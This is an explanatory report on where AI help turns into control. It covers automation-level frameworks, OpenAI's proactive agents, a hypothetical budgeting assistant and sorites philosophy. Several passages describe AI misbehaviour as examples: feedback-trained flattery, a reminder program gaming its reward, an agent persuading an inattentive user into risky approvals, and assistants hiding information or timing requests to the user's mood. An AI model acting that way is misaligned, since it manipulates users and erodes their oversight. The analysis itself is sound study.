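# From Passive Tools to Total Optimisation: Can a Stopping Point Be Defined for Helpful AI?

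## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

A calculator does a sum only when someone types one in. A personal AI assistant can read its user's email, pick out the bills that need attention, choose which news goes into a morning summary, and draft replies to some messages while leaving the rest. Both save their users work, but the calculator's user decides what the problem is before the machine does anything, whereas the assistant has already made many of those decisions by the time its user opens the app.

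AI help can fall anywhere between these two and could go well past the second. Passive tools are at the near end. They compute what someone asks for and do nothing more. The far end is total optimisation, where a system selects the outcomes of a person's life and arranges their surroundings to bring those outcomes about. The surroundings include the person's information environment, meaning everything they read, hear and see, and its order and timing. No product on sale goes that far. This report calls the whole range "the scale".

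Somewhere along the scale, help seems to turn into control, meaning influence under which outcomes follow the system's selection rather than the person's. The question is where this happens, and whether anyone can define the point well enough for a developer to build a system that stops short of it, or for a regulator to tell whether a product has passed it. A stopping point is a place on the scale beyond which a system should not go. People can disagree about where it lies and whether it exists.

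### Control and shared goals

A more familiar but separate worry about AI is that a system will pursue goals its user does not have. Either problem can occur without the other.

Suppose a woman tells her assistant that she wants to lose weight. The assistant filters restaurant advertisements out of what she reads, declines a friend's dinner invitation before she sees it, and schedules a walk instead. She loses weight and is pleased. The assistant pursued her goal throughout, and it also decided how she spent her evening. A price-comparison site that ranks insurance policies by the commission it earns is pursuing its own goal, not the customer's. But a customer who knows how such sites make money can scroll past the top results and choose the fourth policy herself.

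*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a book-length study mostly from Google DeepMind and Google Research, covers the two problems in separate chapters, one on value alignment and one on influence. It defines an advanced assistant as an artificial agent with a natural language interface that plans and carries out sequences of actions for a user, in line with the user's expectations. The diet assistant could meet that definition, since its user expected help with her weight and got it. An assistant can therefore do what its user expects without settling the question of control.

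A person's loss of control over her life could partly be understood as a failure of alignment, since a system with all of her goals would also have her wish to run her own life. But a developer who wants to build that wish into a system has to say what counts as running one's own life, which is the original question. Goals also change, and Gabriel and colleagues expect people to turn to assistants when they make long-term plans or choose life goals. If an assistant has helped to form a goal, comparing its behaviour with that goal reveals little about who was in charge.

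### How a system comes to prefer one outcome

Optimisation means pushing the future towards outcomes that rank high by some standard. The philosopher Danaher uses this idea to define an AI assistant in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*. An assistant, on his definition, is a program that can be given a target, such as finding the best restaurant in the area, and then selects the option that does best on a specific metric. He admits that the definition is broad. It covers narrow programs that solve one kind of problem as well as general ones. Even a restaurant search optimises, so optimisation alone cannot be what makes a system controlling. It matters more how much the system can change to get a high score, and who picked the metric.

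An objective function is the standard written as a rule that gives each outcome a number. A route planner might give each route one point per minute and two points per pound of toll, then pick the route with the lowest total. A motorway that takes 30 minutes and costs £6 scores 42. A back road that takes 38 minutes and costs nothing scores 38, so the planner picks the back road. If the designer counts one point per pound instead of two, the motorway scores 36 and the planner picks that. The driver sees a recommended route either way, and may never learn that the designer chose a weight for tolls.

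Designers often cannot write down a rule for what they want, so they train a system with rewards. A reward is a number that the training process assigns to something the system has done, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. For example, a reminder program might earn 1 when the user ticks off a reminder and 0 when the user ignores it. The program might learn to send reminders when people have time to act on them, as its designer intended. But it might instead learn to remind people of things they were about to do anyway, because people tick those off at once and the reward is the same.

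When a system is trained on user feedback, the numbers come from people's reactions. Suppose someone asks whether a business plan is any good, and the system produces two answers, one listing three problems and one praising the plan. If most people rate the praise higher, training makes praise more likely, even though nobody at the company intended to build a system that flatters. Because a rating records what pleased a person at that moment, it cannot show whether the answer served them a year later.

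A recommender system ranks items for a particular person, usually by predicting how that person will respond. Suppose a video site predicts a 30% chance that a viewer will watch a ten-minute clip to the end, and a 10% chance for a twenty-minute one. If the site ranks clips by expected minutes watched, counting only complete viewings, they score 3 and 2, so the shorter one ranks first. Real systems combine many such signals. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse* describes a daily briefing, since discontinued, that selected topics from what ChatGPT remembered about the user, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, direct requests, connected apps and the news.

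A recommender also changes the person whose responses it predicts. A viewer who gets gardening videos every morning for a month will probably come to know and care more about gardening. The system's predictions can therefore come true either because it correctly predicted the viewer's existing tastes or because it changed them, and minutes watched do not distinguish the two.

### Three claims that people run together

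Arguments about where help ends tend to slide between three claims:

1. There is no difference between help and control.
2. There is a difference, but no sharp boundary.
3. There is a boundary, but we cannot state it.

A series of example assistants makes the claims easier to distinguish. The first shows its user an electricity bill on request. The second sends a reminder before the bill is due. The third sorts all the user's bills by urgency, and the fourth leaves out bills it rates as trivial. The fifth hides every offer from rival suppliers, so the user stays with the present one and never learns that there was a choice.

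Someone who sees no difference between help and control can point out that all help changes what happens, and that even simple tools change how people think. Danaher's account of assistants supports the second point. He treats them as a new kind of cognitive artefact, a thing that helps with a mental task, like a map, notebook or calculator. Drawing on Donald Norman, he notes that people do better at arithmetic with pen and paper because they replace the task of juggling imagined numbers with that of reading and writing real ones. A new artefact therefore alters the whole setting in which its owner thinks. The objector can then ask whether the assistant that hides the rival offers differs in kind from a calculator.

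Danaher discusses a similar inference drawn from Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates complains that writing will weaken memory. People cite the passage to dismiss worries about new technology, arguing that Socrates was wrong about writing and so today's critics are wrong about AI. Danaher replies that technologies in the same family can still differ in their uses and consequences, and that we have hindsight about writing but not yet about assistants. His first point also counts against the claim that all influence is control. One pair of cases that differ in the way that matters is enough to refute the claim that there is no difference. The two ends of the series seem to be such a pair, because the user of the plainest assistant can look for another supplier, while the user of the last one has no reason to think of doing so.

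This is consistent with the claim that there is no sharp boundary, just as day differs from night even though no particular minute separates them. On this view, nobody will discover the exact assistant in the series at which help stops, because there is no such fact. People could still choose a stopping point, much as legislators choose a voting age without supposing that citizens change overnight on a birthday. They would have to defend the choice by its results.

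A boundary that exists but is hard to state would be more like grammar. Fluent speakers notice at once that a sentence is wrong, but few can state the rule it breaks. If the boundary between help and control is like that, people who look at the same cases should mostly agree on how to judge them, but not on a definition. A developer could then collect those judgments, and perhaps train a system on them, without first having a definition. If people also disagree widely about the cases, the claim that such a boundary exists loses much of its support.

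The usual argument is that each step in the series is small, so there is no sharp boundary, and so the two ends do not differ. That last conclusion needs a separate argument. Similarly, if every attempt to define control runs into counterexamples, this does not show that there was nothing to define, because all three claims fit that result about equally well.

### What ChatGPT does by default in late 2026

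The more active assistants in that series are close to products that people can already buy. ChatGPT is a useful case because it has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). The discussion below relies mainly on OpenAI's own descriptions, which are good evidence of the system's settings and intended functions but weaker evidence of how it behaves in use.

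With memory on, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved notes, the user's standing instructions, files and the content of connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. The system selects which of these are relevant to an answer, and can also use them to rewrite a web search, for example by adding a dietary preference from an earlier chat to a restaurant search. Memory then supplies part of what Danaher calls the metric. A list of sources may appear under the answer, though OpenAI warns that it may not show every factor. Users can correct or delete what the system remembers and can turn memory off. OpenAI's help page does not list a default setting for personal accounts. BGR, a technology news site, reported in 2025 that saved memories were on by default everywhere except in the EU, but that may have changed since.

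Unprompted suggestions have had a less steady history. *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) explained that OpenAI launched the daily briefing because a system that only answers questions is limited by what its users know to ask for. Pulse did research overnight and could read a user's Gmail and Google Calendar only if the user switched that on. In mid-2026 OpenAI replaced Pulse with scheduled tasks, which users set up themselves, and said that unprompted help works best when the user can steer it.

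That looked like a small step back towards the request. Then in late September OpenAI introduced dots, which its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe as always-on agents that keep working between conversations. The user gives a dot a goal, connects apps to it and defines what it may do alone. For large organisations on the Enterprise plan, dots were off by default at launch. Nine weeks later they were on by default, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, which advertises that dots "find ways to help before you ask". A dot might spot an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal. It might also notice that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the user approves.

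Since October, OpenAI's coding tool Codex has offered some subscribers a prediction of their own next message. The feature is in beta and on by default. Users press Tab to accept the suggestion, can edit it, and still have to send it. Even so, the system now drafts the request as well as the reply, whereas calculator users have to come up with the request entirely themselves.

ChatGPT also acts in other applications. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) introduced an agent that works across a user's apps and files, for hours if necessary. Several checks apply to actions of this kind:

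- Before a dot pays for anything, the user reviews the merchant, the items, the total and the card, and then authorises the payment with a face or fingerprint scan, as OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of the release notes, explains.
- Agents that businesses set up for their staff must by default ask before they change anything in another app. OpenAI's *ChatGPT workspace agents for enterprise and business* adds that some apps allow a "Never ask" setting.
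- Dots come with built-in rules about when to act alone and when to ask, and users can add their own. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* quotes the company's assurance that a dot's background research uses read-only tools, which cannot send messages or change what is in an app.

By December OpenAI was reporting that dots had become less likely to ask again for permission they already had, but still checked before "important actions". The dot evidently helps decide which actions are important.

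All these checks apply to actions the assistant takes outside the conversation, such as payments, messages and edits. They don't cover how it chooses what to bring to the user's attention, which it can do with read-only access. A user can open a dot's profile to see its current tasks and what it is watching, but a bill that the dot read and passed over as unremarkable would probably not appear there.

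## How to describe where a system stands on the scale

Like OpenAI's approval checks, most established ways of describing automation cover what a system does but not how it chooses what to show. They are still worth learning because they replace vague phrases like "more autonomous" with things an outsider can check.

### Ten levels for a single decision

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people and computers could share control of remotely operated undersea vehicles. People at the time tended to call a system either automated or not, according to the book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, and the pair proposed levels of automation as an alternative. Suppose a program could move someone's spare cash into a savings account. In the condensed version of the scale that later work usually cites, the ten levels would look like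 this:

1. The customer does everything herself.
2. The program lists all the accounts she could use.
3. It narrows the list to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It moves the money if she approves.
6. It gives her a limited time to object, then moves the money.
7. It moves the money and always tells her afterwards.
8. It moves the money and tells her only if she asks.
9. It moves the money and tells her only if it decides to.
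10. It decides everything and ignores her.

At level 5 the program moves her money only if she approves, but at level 6 it also does so if she is on holiday and misses the message. The program does the same thing with her money at levels 7, 8 and 9, except that she is less likely to hear about it at each higher level.

*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) points out that the original table covered decisions "for a single elemental decisive step". Researchers went on to apply it to whole systems, and Sheridan later said he was surprised at how seriously they took it. This wider use is a problem because almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if the task is small enough. Johnson and colleagues mention self-driving cars in a robotics contest that could follow a road but not deal with traffic. Such a car is fully autonomous at following an empty road but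 only semi-autonomous at driving through a city.

They also question whether the levels run in order, because a program that filters the options may hold the power if the person has no other way to find out what they are. Suppose a level 3 program shortlists three savings accounts out of forty for a customer who never sees the other thirty-seven. A level 5 program proposes one account to a customer who can see all forty, and she turns it down. The level 5 program ranks higher but has less influence over where the money goes.

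The word "autonomy" adds to the confusion, because it can mean either needing no help or being free from outside control. Johnson and colleagues contrast a robot vacuum cleaner, which can clean a room without help, with the Mars rover, which NASA's engineers kept under tight control. A money assistant might likewise be able to switch energy suppliers but not have permission to.

Despite these problems, researchers still use the ten levels as a reference point. For example, *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) matches its own five levels of AI autonomy to ranges on the 1978 scale.

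### A separate level for each function

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each function has its own level of automation, so a system is described by four levels rather than one. A bank's fraud software might automatically gather and analyse data on every payment and freeze suspicious ones, but leave a clerk to release them. A budgeting app might automate gathering and analysis to the same level but leave every decision and action to its user.

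The profile captures part of what a news feed does. A feed collects and ranks articles by itself and takes no other action, so it scores high on gathering and analysing and low on acting. But the profile measures only how much of the work the machine does. Suppose two apps each collect forty energy tariffs and show five. One drops the expensive tariffs, and the other drops those that pay it no commission. Their profiles are identical, even though customers of the second app will probably pay more.

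Parasuraman and colleagues recognise that automation changes what people do as well as taking over some of their work. But in a cockpit or control room, the job sets the operator's aims. People managing their own money can change their aims, and the four functions provide no way to record that an assistant caused the change.

Inferring people's behaviour from such a profile is also risky. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to Kaber, agree that models based on human information processing may describe operators of complex systems poorly, in which case the models' predictions don't match what researchers observe in real workplaces.

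### Levels named after the user's role

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) focus on the user rather than the machine. They define an agent's autonomy as how far its developers have designed it to run without the user's involvement. They illustrate five levels with a single agent that has the same model and tools at every level. Its user asks for help working out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

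| Level | User's role | What happens with the research request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search queries and summarises reports when asked. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user can take over at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for preferences. The user can comment or pause it but may not be able to take over. |
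| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off. |
| 5 | Observer | The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. |

The difference between levels 3 and 4 can be as small as how the agent asks a question. At level 3 it may ask what the user wants from the final report, while at level 4 it has already chosen a casual document with bullet points and asks the user to approve it.

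Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a choice that developers make separately from how capable the agent is. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping for the user's feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

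They also sketch a way to measure the level. Evaluators first have the agent attempt a set of tasks without help. If it succeeds often enough, it is at level 5. If it fails, they let a standby user give approvals, then preferences, and so on, until the agent passes. The kind of help it needed determines its level. This is more concrete than anything in the older models, but evaluators record only what the user contributes to the task, not what the agent gets the user to believe or want.

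When Feng and colleagues discuss approvers, they ask how developers could stop a misaligned agent from gradually persuading an inattentive user to approve risky actions. But persuasion does not affect an agent's level, and it can also occur at lower levels. If the operator in their example accepts every search query the level 1 agent suggests, the agent has largely decided what she reads about the economy, but she still counts as being in charge.

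These schemes can also use the same label for different things. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, includes an older set of levels from Morris and colleagues, named after the AI's role. In that set, "consultant" is level 2 and means an AI that gives substantial help when a person calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, "consultant" is level 3 and means a person whom the AI consults.

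Leaving out influence matters when organisations use the levels to decide how closely to supervise a system. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts the five user roles and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. On that rule alone, an agent that drafts a shortlist for a manager to choose from would get lighter controls than one that books meeting rooms unsupervised, even if the manager never looks beyond the shortlist.

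### Eight versions of one money assistant

Ruth takes home £2,100 a month and wants to save £200 of it. Here are eight assistants she might use. Each is a separate product and has only the features described.

1. **Calculator.** Ruth types in what she spent this month, and it gives her the total.
2. **Overspending alerts.** It reads her card payments and sends a message when she passes £160 on takeaways, a limit she chose.
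3. **Budget advice.** When Ruth asks, it goes through a year of payments, takes account of what she is saving for, and recommends cutting takeaways to £90 a month.
4. **Reordered notifications.** It sorts every notification on her phone by a fixed rule. Messages from the bank and about bills come first, then messages from friends, then shop offers. It deletes nothing.
5. **Negotiated bills.** It notices that her broadband contract is about to end, bargains with the provider, and signs a new one at £31 a month instead of £42. Ruth told it at the outset never to accept more than 18 months, and it tells her about the deal afterwards.
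6. **Filtered news and adverts.** It removes adverts and articles that might tempt her to spend outside her budget, such as a feature on cheap flights to Lisbon. It uses her past purchases to judge what might tempt her.
7. **Messages timed to her mood.** It estimates her mood from how she types and sleeps, and suggests moving money into savings when she is most likely to agree. It tries different moments and keeps the ones that work. It hides nothing from her.
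8. **Arranged surroundings.** It works out that Ruth should save £320 a month, not £200. Over several weeks it shows her articles about early retirement, orders groceries before she gets hungry enough for a takeaway, and books free events for the evenings when her friends usually go to restaurants. Then it shows her three budgets. She picks the one that saves £320, and nobody has pressed her to.

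Version 5 goes somewhat further than OpenAI's dots, which need the user's authorisation before they pay for anything. The later versions draw partly on *A Personal AI Maturity Model (PAIMM)* (Miessler, 2025), a forecast by a builder of personal AI systems. It describes nine levels, from early chatbots to an assistant that Miessler expects within five to ten years. At the top level, the assistant rewrites abusive messages before its owner sees them and removes extremist propaganda from feeds. When it detects an hour of negative self-talk, it makes the lighting warmer and starts a playlist before suggesting a walk. One of Miessler's examples is a morning in which the assistant has moved a meeting, paid the bills and queued up the news, with "zero decisions made" by the owner.

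This is one enthusiast's view of where products are heading, not evidence that anyone has built such an assistant or that it would work. Miessler warns that an attacker or a government could use one to manipulate people. He also divides progress into six spectrums, including what the system knows about its owner, how proactive it is and which tools it can use. None of them measures how much the system controls what its owner sees, although his top level relies heavily on that control.

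### Scoring the versions

The following six dimensions keep what is useful in the older models and add what they leave out. The first five run from 0 to 3.

- **Initiative.** The assistant works only when Ruth asks (0), responds to conditions she set (1), works unprompted on a job she gave it (2), or takes on new jobs by itself (3).
- **Scope.** It deals with one sum (0), part of her finances (1), all of them (2), or things besides money (3).
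- **Authority to act.** This covers spending money, making contracts or bookings, writing to other people and controlling devices. The assistant can do none of this (0), needs approval each time (1), acts alone within limits Ruth set (2), or sets its own limits (3).
- **Knowledge of the user.** It has only what she types in (0), the records it needs for one job (1), a long history that reveals her habits or goals (2), or an estimate of her mood and likely response (3).
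- **Control of the information environment.** It shows her only what she asked for (0), adds messages of its own (1), reorders what other people send (2), or decides what she doesn't see (3).
- **Reactions in the objective.** This is a yes or a no. It is a yes if the system scores better when Ruth responds in a particular way.

| Version | Initiative | Scope | Authority | Knowledge | Information | Reactions |
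| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Calculator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 2. Overspending alerts | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 3. Budget advice | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | No |
| 4. Reordered notifications | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | No |
| 5. Negotiated bills | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 6. Filtered news and adverts | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | No |
| 7. Messages timed to mood | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
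| 8. Arranged surroundings | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Yes |

The scores don't rise steadily from one version in the list to the next. One version is clearly further along than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By that test, the calculator comes first and the arranged surroundings come last. The six versions in between form 15 pairs, and 8 of those pairs can't be ordered. Every step from version 2 to version 7 goes up on at least one dimension and down on another.

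The bill negotiator and the news filter are the clearest example of two systems that can't be ranked against each other. The filter can't spend money or write to anyone, but it decides which articles and adverts Ruth never sees. The negotiator can commit her to an 18-month contract but doesn't affect what she reads. Other people might score a few cells differently, but they would have to change the products themselves to rank one above the other.

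One could rank the systems by adding up their points, but the ranking would depend on the weights, as it did for the route planner that counted minutes and tolls. Before counting reactions, the news filter has 10 points and the mood-timed messages have 8. The filter is further along the scale if the messages' yes for reactions is worth one point, but the messages are further along if it is worth three. The right weight depends on whether one thinks it worse to hide things from Ruth or to learn when she will say yes.

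The older models give odd results when applied only to the decision that Ruth knows she is making. In version 8 she chooses from three budgets, so the assistant is at level 3 on Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale. The broadband negotiator, which acts and then reports, is at level 7. On the five-level scheme of Feng and colleagues, Ruth looks like an operator when she picks her budget, because the assistant offers options and she decides. But the assistant alone chose the articles, the groceries and the free evenings that came before, which puts it at level 7 or above on the 1978 scale. Both models can therefore describe what version 8 does only if someone thinks to list those earlier decisions.

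### What to record before proposing a stopping point

A description should therefore begin with a list of decisions, including decisions about what the user sees and when. Each can have its own level and scores. The news filter makes hundreds of small decisions a day about Ruth's reading and none about her bank account, and a single grade for the product would hide that difference.

When the system filters something, it also matters whether the user can find out what it left out. Ruth can scroll down to the shop offers that version 4 moved to the bottom. A version 6 that kept removed articles in a folder would differ from one that didn't, even though both would score 3 on information.

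The objective needs a separate entry that names whoever chose it, because users can't see it on the screen. Version 3 gets a "no" for reactions as long as it calculates its advice from Ruth's payments and goals. If the company started training it on users' thumbs-up ratings, the "no" would become a "yes", and Ruth might notice only that the advice had become more pleasant to read.

Descriptions also go out of date. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may operate, which a developer would have to renew whenever the agent's tools or surroundings changed. A change in settings can also make a description outdated. For example, a description of OpenAI's dots written at launch would have been wrong by December about the default for Enterprise customers.

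Finally, a description needs to include how much the person relies on the system. If Ruth gets all her news through version 6, it controls most of what she learns about the world, but the same version with the same settings controls much less if she also reads a newspaper. Simple products can matter a great deal to someone who relies on them, and *Defining AI Agents* lists over-reliance as a risk even for agents at the first level of autonomy.

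Such a record shows what a proposed limit would cover. For example, a rule that an assistant must get approval before it signs anything limits authority to act, so it would stop version 5 as described but leave versions 6 and 7 unchanged. The old distinction between tools and agents is similarly narrow, since it mostly concerns initiative and authority. Anyone who argues that the eight versions are separated by small steps has to specify the dimension on which the steps are small.

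## Does gradual change rule out a stopping point?

The case against any stopping point fits into three lines:

1. Version 1, the calculator, is help.
2. If one version is help, so is the next, slightly stronger one.
3. So total optimisation is help.

Philosophers call this kind of argument a sorites, after the Greek word for a heap. In the original, one grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding one grain can never create a heap, so a million grains are not a heap either.

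According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), such an argument needs cases ordered along a dimension that determines whether the word applies. Neighbouring cases must differ only slightly, and the word must be true of the first case and false of the last. Ruth's eight assistants don't qualify, because they differ on several dimensions at once and some of the steps are large. Anyone who thinks control begins at the news filter can reject line 2 at that step.

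The argument is stronger if it uses a single assistant with a dial. Suppose the assistant writes Ruth a short news summary every morning and hides some of the articles, adverts and messages that would otherwise reach her phone. At setting 0 it hides nothing. At setting 1 it hides the 1% of items it rates most likely to make her overspend, at setting 2 it hides 2%, and so on. At setting 100 she sees only the summary. Setting 0 looks like help and setting 100 looks like control, yet it is hard to believe that hiding one more item in a hundred could turn help into control.

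But the same reasoning works in reverse. Setting 100 is control, and showing Ruth one more item in a hundred would hardly put her back in charge, so setting 99 is control, and so on down to setting 0. If one click never matters, every setting is both help and control, so the idea that one click never matters must be wrong. Someone could escape the contradiction by insisting that setting 100 really is help, but they would then have to defend that claim directly, without relying on the small steps.

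### Where the argument breaks

Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, think line 2 is false at one exact place. Perhaps setting 37 is help and setting 38 is not. On Williamson's account, the way people use a word fixes its boundary, and nobody can survey all of that use. Someone who correctly said "help" at 37 would have wrongly said the same at 38, so she was right by luck. In a variant by Delia Graff Fara, the boundary also moves with the speaker's interests, so it is never between the two settings the speaker is comparing.

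Even epistemicists grant that this is hard to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that nobody could recognise the rule that turns usage into a boundary, so the theory seems to add mysteries. If it is right, though, a developer working near the middle of the dial could be on the wrong side of a real boundary without being able to tell, which would be a reason to stay well below the middle.

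Supervaluationists think people have never settled exactly what words like "help" cover. Suppose the reasonable precise definitions of "help" put the last helpful setting anywhere from 20 to 60. Supervaluationists count a sentence as true if it is true on all of these definitions, false if it is false on all of them, and neither otherwise. "Setting 10 is help" is therefore true, "setting 90 is help" is false, and "setting 40 is help" is neither. "Some setting is the last helpful one" is true, because every definition has a last helpful setting, though not always the same one. So line 2 is false even though nobody can name the click at which it fails. Critics find it odd that there can be a last helpful setting when no particular setting is the last. They also ask why the unclear region should begin sharply at 20 and end sharply at 60.

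On degree theories, "this is help" can be partly true. Suppose its truth value is 1 at setting 0 and falls by 0.01 with each click until it reaches 0 at setting 100. In a standard degree logic, which goes back to Jan Łukasiewicz, when B is less true than A, the value of "if A, then B" is 1 minus the difference between their values. The conditional for each click therefore has the value 0.99, which is almost true, and that would explain why people accept every step. But the small losses add up over a hundred clicks, and the conclusion has the value 0. Some degree theorists reject the argument because its premises are not all fully true. Kenton Machina instead counts an argument as valid only if its conclusion is at least as true as its least true premise, and this argument fails that test.

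The obvious objection is that the numbers have no clear source. Another is that some cases can't be ranked at all. If two reddish patches differ in hue and brightness, there may be no answer to which is redder. The bill negotiator and the news filter raise the same difficulty.

Diana Raffman, writing in 1994, considered what happens when someone must classify each case in turn. Suppose an interviewer takes Ruth up the dial one click at a time, and at 45 she says the setting no longer counts as help. On Raffman's hypothesis, Ruth's standard shifts at that moment, and she wants to say the same about 44 and 43, which she had just accepted. She therefore never treats two neighbouring settings differently at the same time. Critics reply that this explains the psychology of someone led along a series but doesn't show what is wrong with the argument. Still, if Raffman is right, anyone who collects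 people's judgments about assistants should worry about the order of the questions.

These theories disagree about what a vague boundary is. But Elson points out in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* that theorists widely agree that the general claim "one step never makes the difference" is false. Vagueness therefore gives no reason to think the two ends of the dial are alike. It also doesn't prevent a developer from stopping at setting 10, which counts as help on any reasonable reading of the word.

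### When the steps change the wrong thing

A gradual series can mislead in another way, by changing something that was never the point. Nozick (1974), in *The Tale of the Slave*, asks the reader to imagine being the slave in nine cases:

1. A brutal master beats the slave whenever he likes.
2. The master beats the slave only for breaking stated rules, and allows some free time.
3. He has a group of slaves and shares things out according to need and merit.
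4. He requires only three days' work a week.
5. He lets the slaves take jobs in the city and send him three-sevenths of their wages. He can still recall them in an emergency, change the share, and forbid activities that threaten his income, such as mountain climbing.
6. He lets his 10,000 other slaves make all these decisions by vote.
7. The slave may try to persuade the 10,000 but may not vote.
8. The slave may vote if the others split 5,000 to 5,000, which has never happened.
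9. The others count the slave's vote with their own, so it changes the result only if they tie.

Nozick ends by asking which transition made this no longer the tale of a slave. He gives no answer, but the blog post *A Heap of Slavery* (2008) argues that he meant "none of them", and that the tale is more than a sorites. In a sorites, each added grain makes the pile a little more like a heap. The master in Nozick's tale becomes kinder, and one master then becomes many, but the post argues that no step makes the slave any freer, because slavery never depended on how kindly the master behaved.

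Nozick's tale applies to AI only by analogy. Suppose Ruth's assistant adopts a friendlier tone, then explains its decisions, then invites her comments. She may welcome each change, but the assistant could still decide everything it decided before. Nozick mentions in passing that a master might let his slave settle any question on which the master was indifferent. An assistant could do the same by asking Ruth to choose only between options it scored equally, so she would make many choices without ever lowering the system's score.

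The tale is less convincing at its end. In case 9 each of the other 10,000 people has one vote, the same as the slave, which makes it strange to call any of them his master. Readers who think that people can govern themselves by majority vote will say that slavery ended somewhere between cases 5 and 9, while readers who agree with Nozick will say that it never ended. The series of cases can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what slavery is. Similarly, a series of assistants can't show where control begins until someone has said what control consists of.

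*The Solved World*, an essay about superintelligence, uses a similar image. It argues that a slave whose generous master never punishes her is still a slave, because her situation depends entirely on his goodwill. It concludes that beyond a certain point, a system that optimises people's lives stops them from being authors of their own lives, and that nobody can specify that point in advance. Even if this is true of the exact point, a developer may still be able to name settings that fall well short of it.

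The essay argues that any areas of life kept off limits to the system would be "enclosures", because the superintelligence would have decided which to preserve. This objection is good when the system draws the line, but weaker when people draw it beforehand and can redraw it. The essay also doubts that people could predict the effects of their limits better than such a system could, which is a problem for limits on a superintelligence but not obviously for limits on a news filter.

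### When every step seems worth taking

Even someone who knows that a series of small steps ends badly may find no good point to stop. The philosopher Warren Quinn introduced the standard example in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). In Elson's summary, a person wears a device that she can never remove, which passes an electric current through her body and has a dial running from 0 to 1,000. Once a week she may turn the dial up by one setting and receive $10,000, but she can never turn it down. She can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but the high ones are agonising.

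Each week the choice looks easy, since $10,000 is a lot of money for a change she can't feel. If she always accepts, she ends up with $10 million and in permanent agony, and would give all the money back to return to 0. She prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, yet she prefers 0 to 1,000. None of these preferences seems foolish by itself, but together they form a cycle, which standard theories of rational choice forbid.

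Quinn thought that she should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and stick to it. But when she reaches that point, one more turn still seems worth taking, so it is unclear why she should keep to the plan.

Tenenbaum and Raffman give a different reply in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. They describe living without pain as a vague project, meaning one that, like writing a book, no particular moment completes. On their view, this project requires the self-torturer to stop somewhere before the pain ruins her life, but not at any particular setting. It also permits her to refuse the next $10,000 at many settings, even though accepting would be the better choice if she looked at that week alone.

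Others think the circle rests on a mistake about pain. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy imagine that she first tries the settings in various orders and describes how each one feels. She might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and the next one 96% of the time. That is evidence of a small difference in pain, which she should weigh against the money, and at some point the money will no longer be enough. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that she may care only about how she feels now, not about how she would describe it on other occasions. They add the case of a smoker for whom every cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. The smoker enjoys each one equally, so the hundredth choice is the same as the first and there is no tipping point.

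Elson defends the standard theory. He thinks the puzzle is a practical sorites, in which someone has to act on a vague judgment and can't just call the case borderline. The judgment here is "the next turn is worth the extra pain". It is clearly true at first and clearly false later, so, as in any sorites, the claim that it is always true is false. In his precise model, each turn adds 5 units of satisfaction from the money, and the pain at a setting, in the same units, is about 1.333 raised to the power of that setting. The tenth turn adds about 4.4 units of pain, so it is worth taking. The eleventh adds about 5.9, so she should stop at 10. Real people don't have such exact values, which makes the best setting hard or impossible to identify, but that doesn't make it rational to go on to the end.

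White (2017) is dissatisfied both with accounts based on when people may revise their plans and with accounts that assess a whole pattern of choices separately from its parts. So philosophers disagree about why the self-torturer should stop, but none of the replies described here implies that she should continue to 1,000.

Ruth's dial is only an analogy for Quinn's. Each click might save her a minute of reading a day, which is worth having, but she would still rather be at 0 than at 100. Unlike the self-torturer, she can turn the dial back. But she needs a reason to, and at a high setting she may not know what she is missing, whereas the self-torturer feels the pain.

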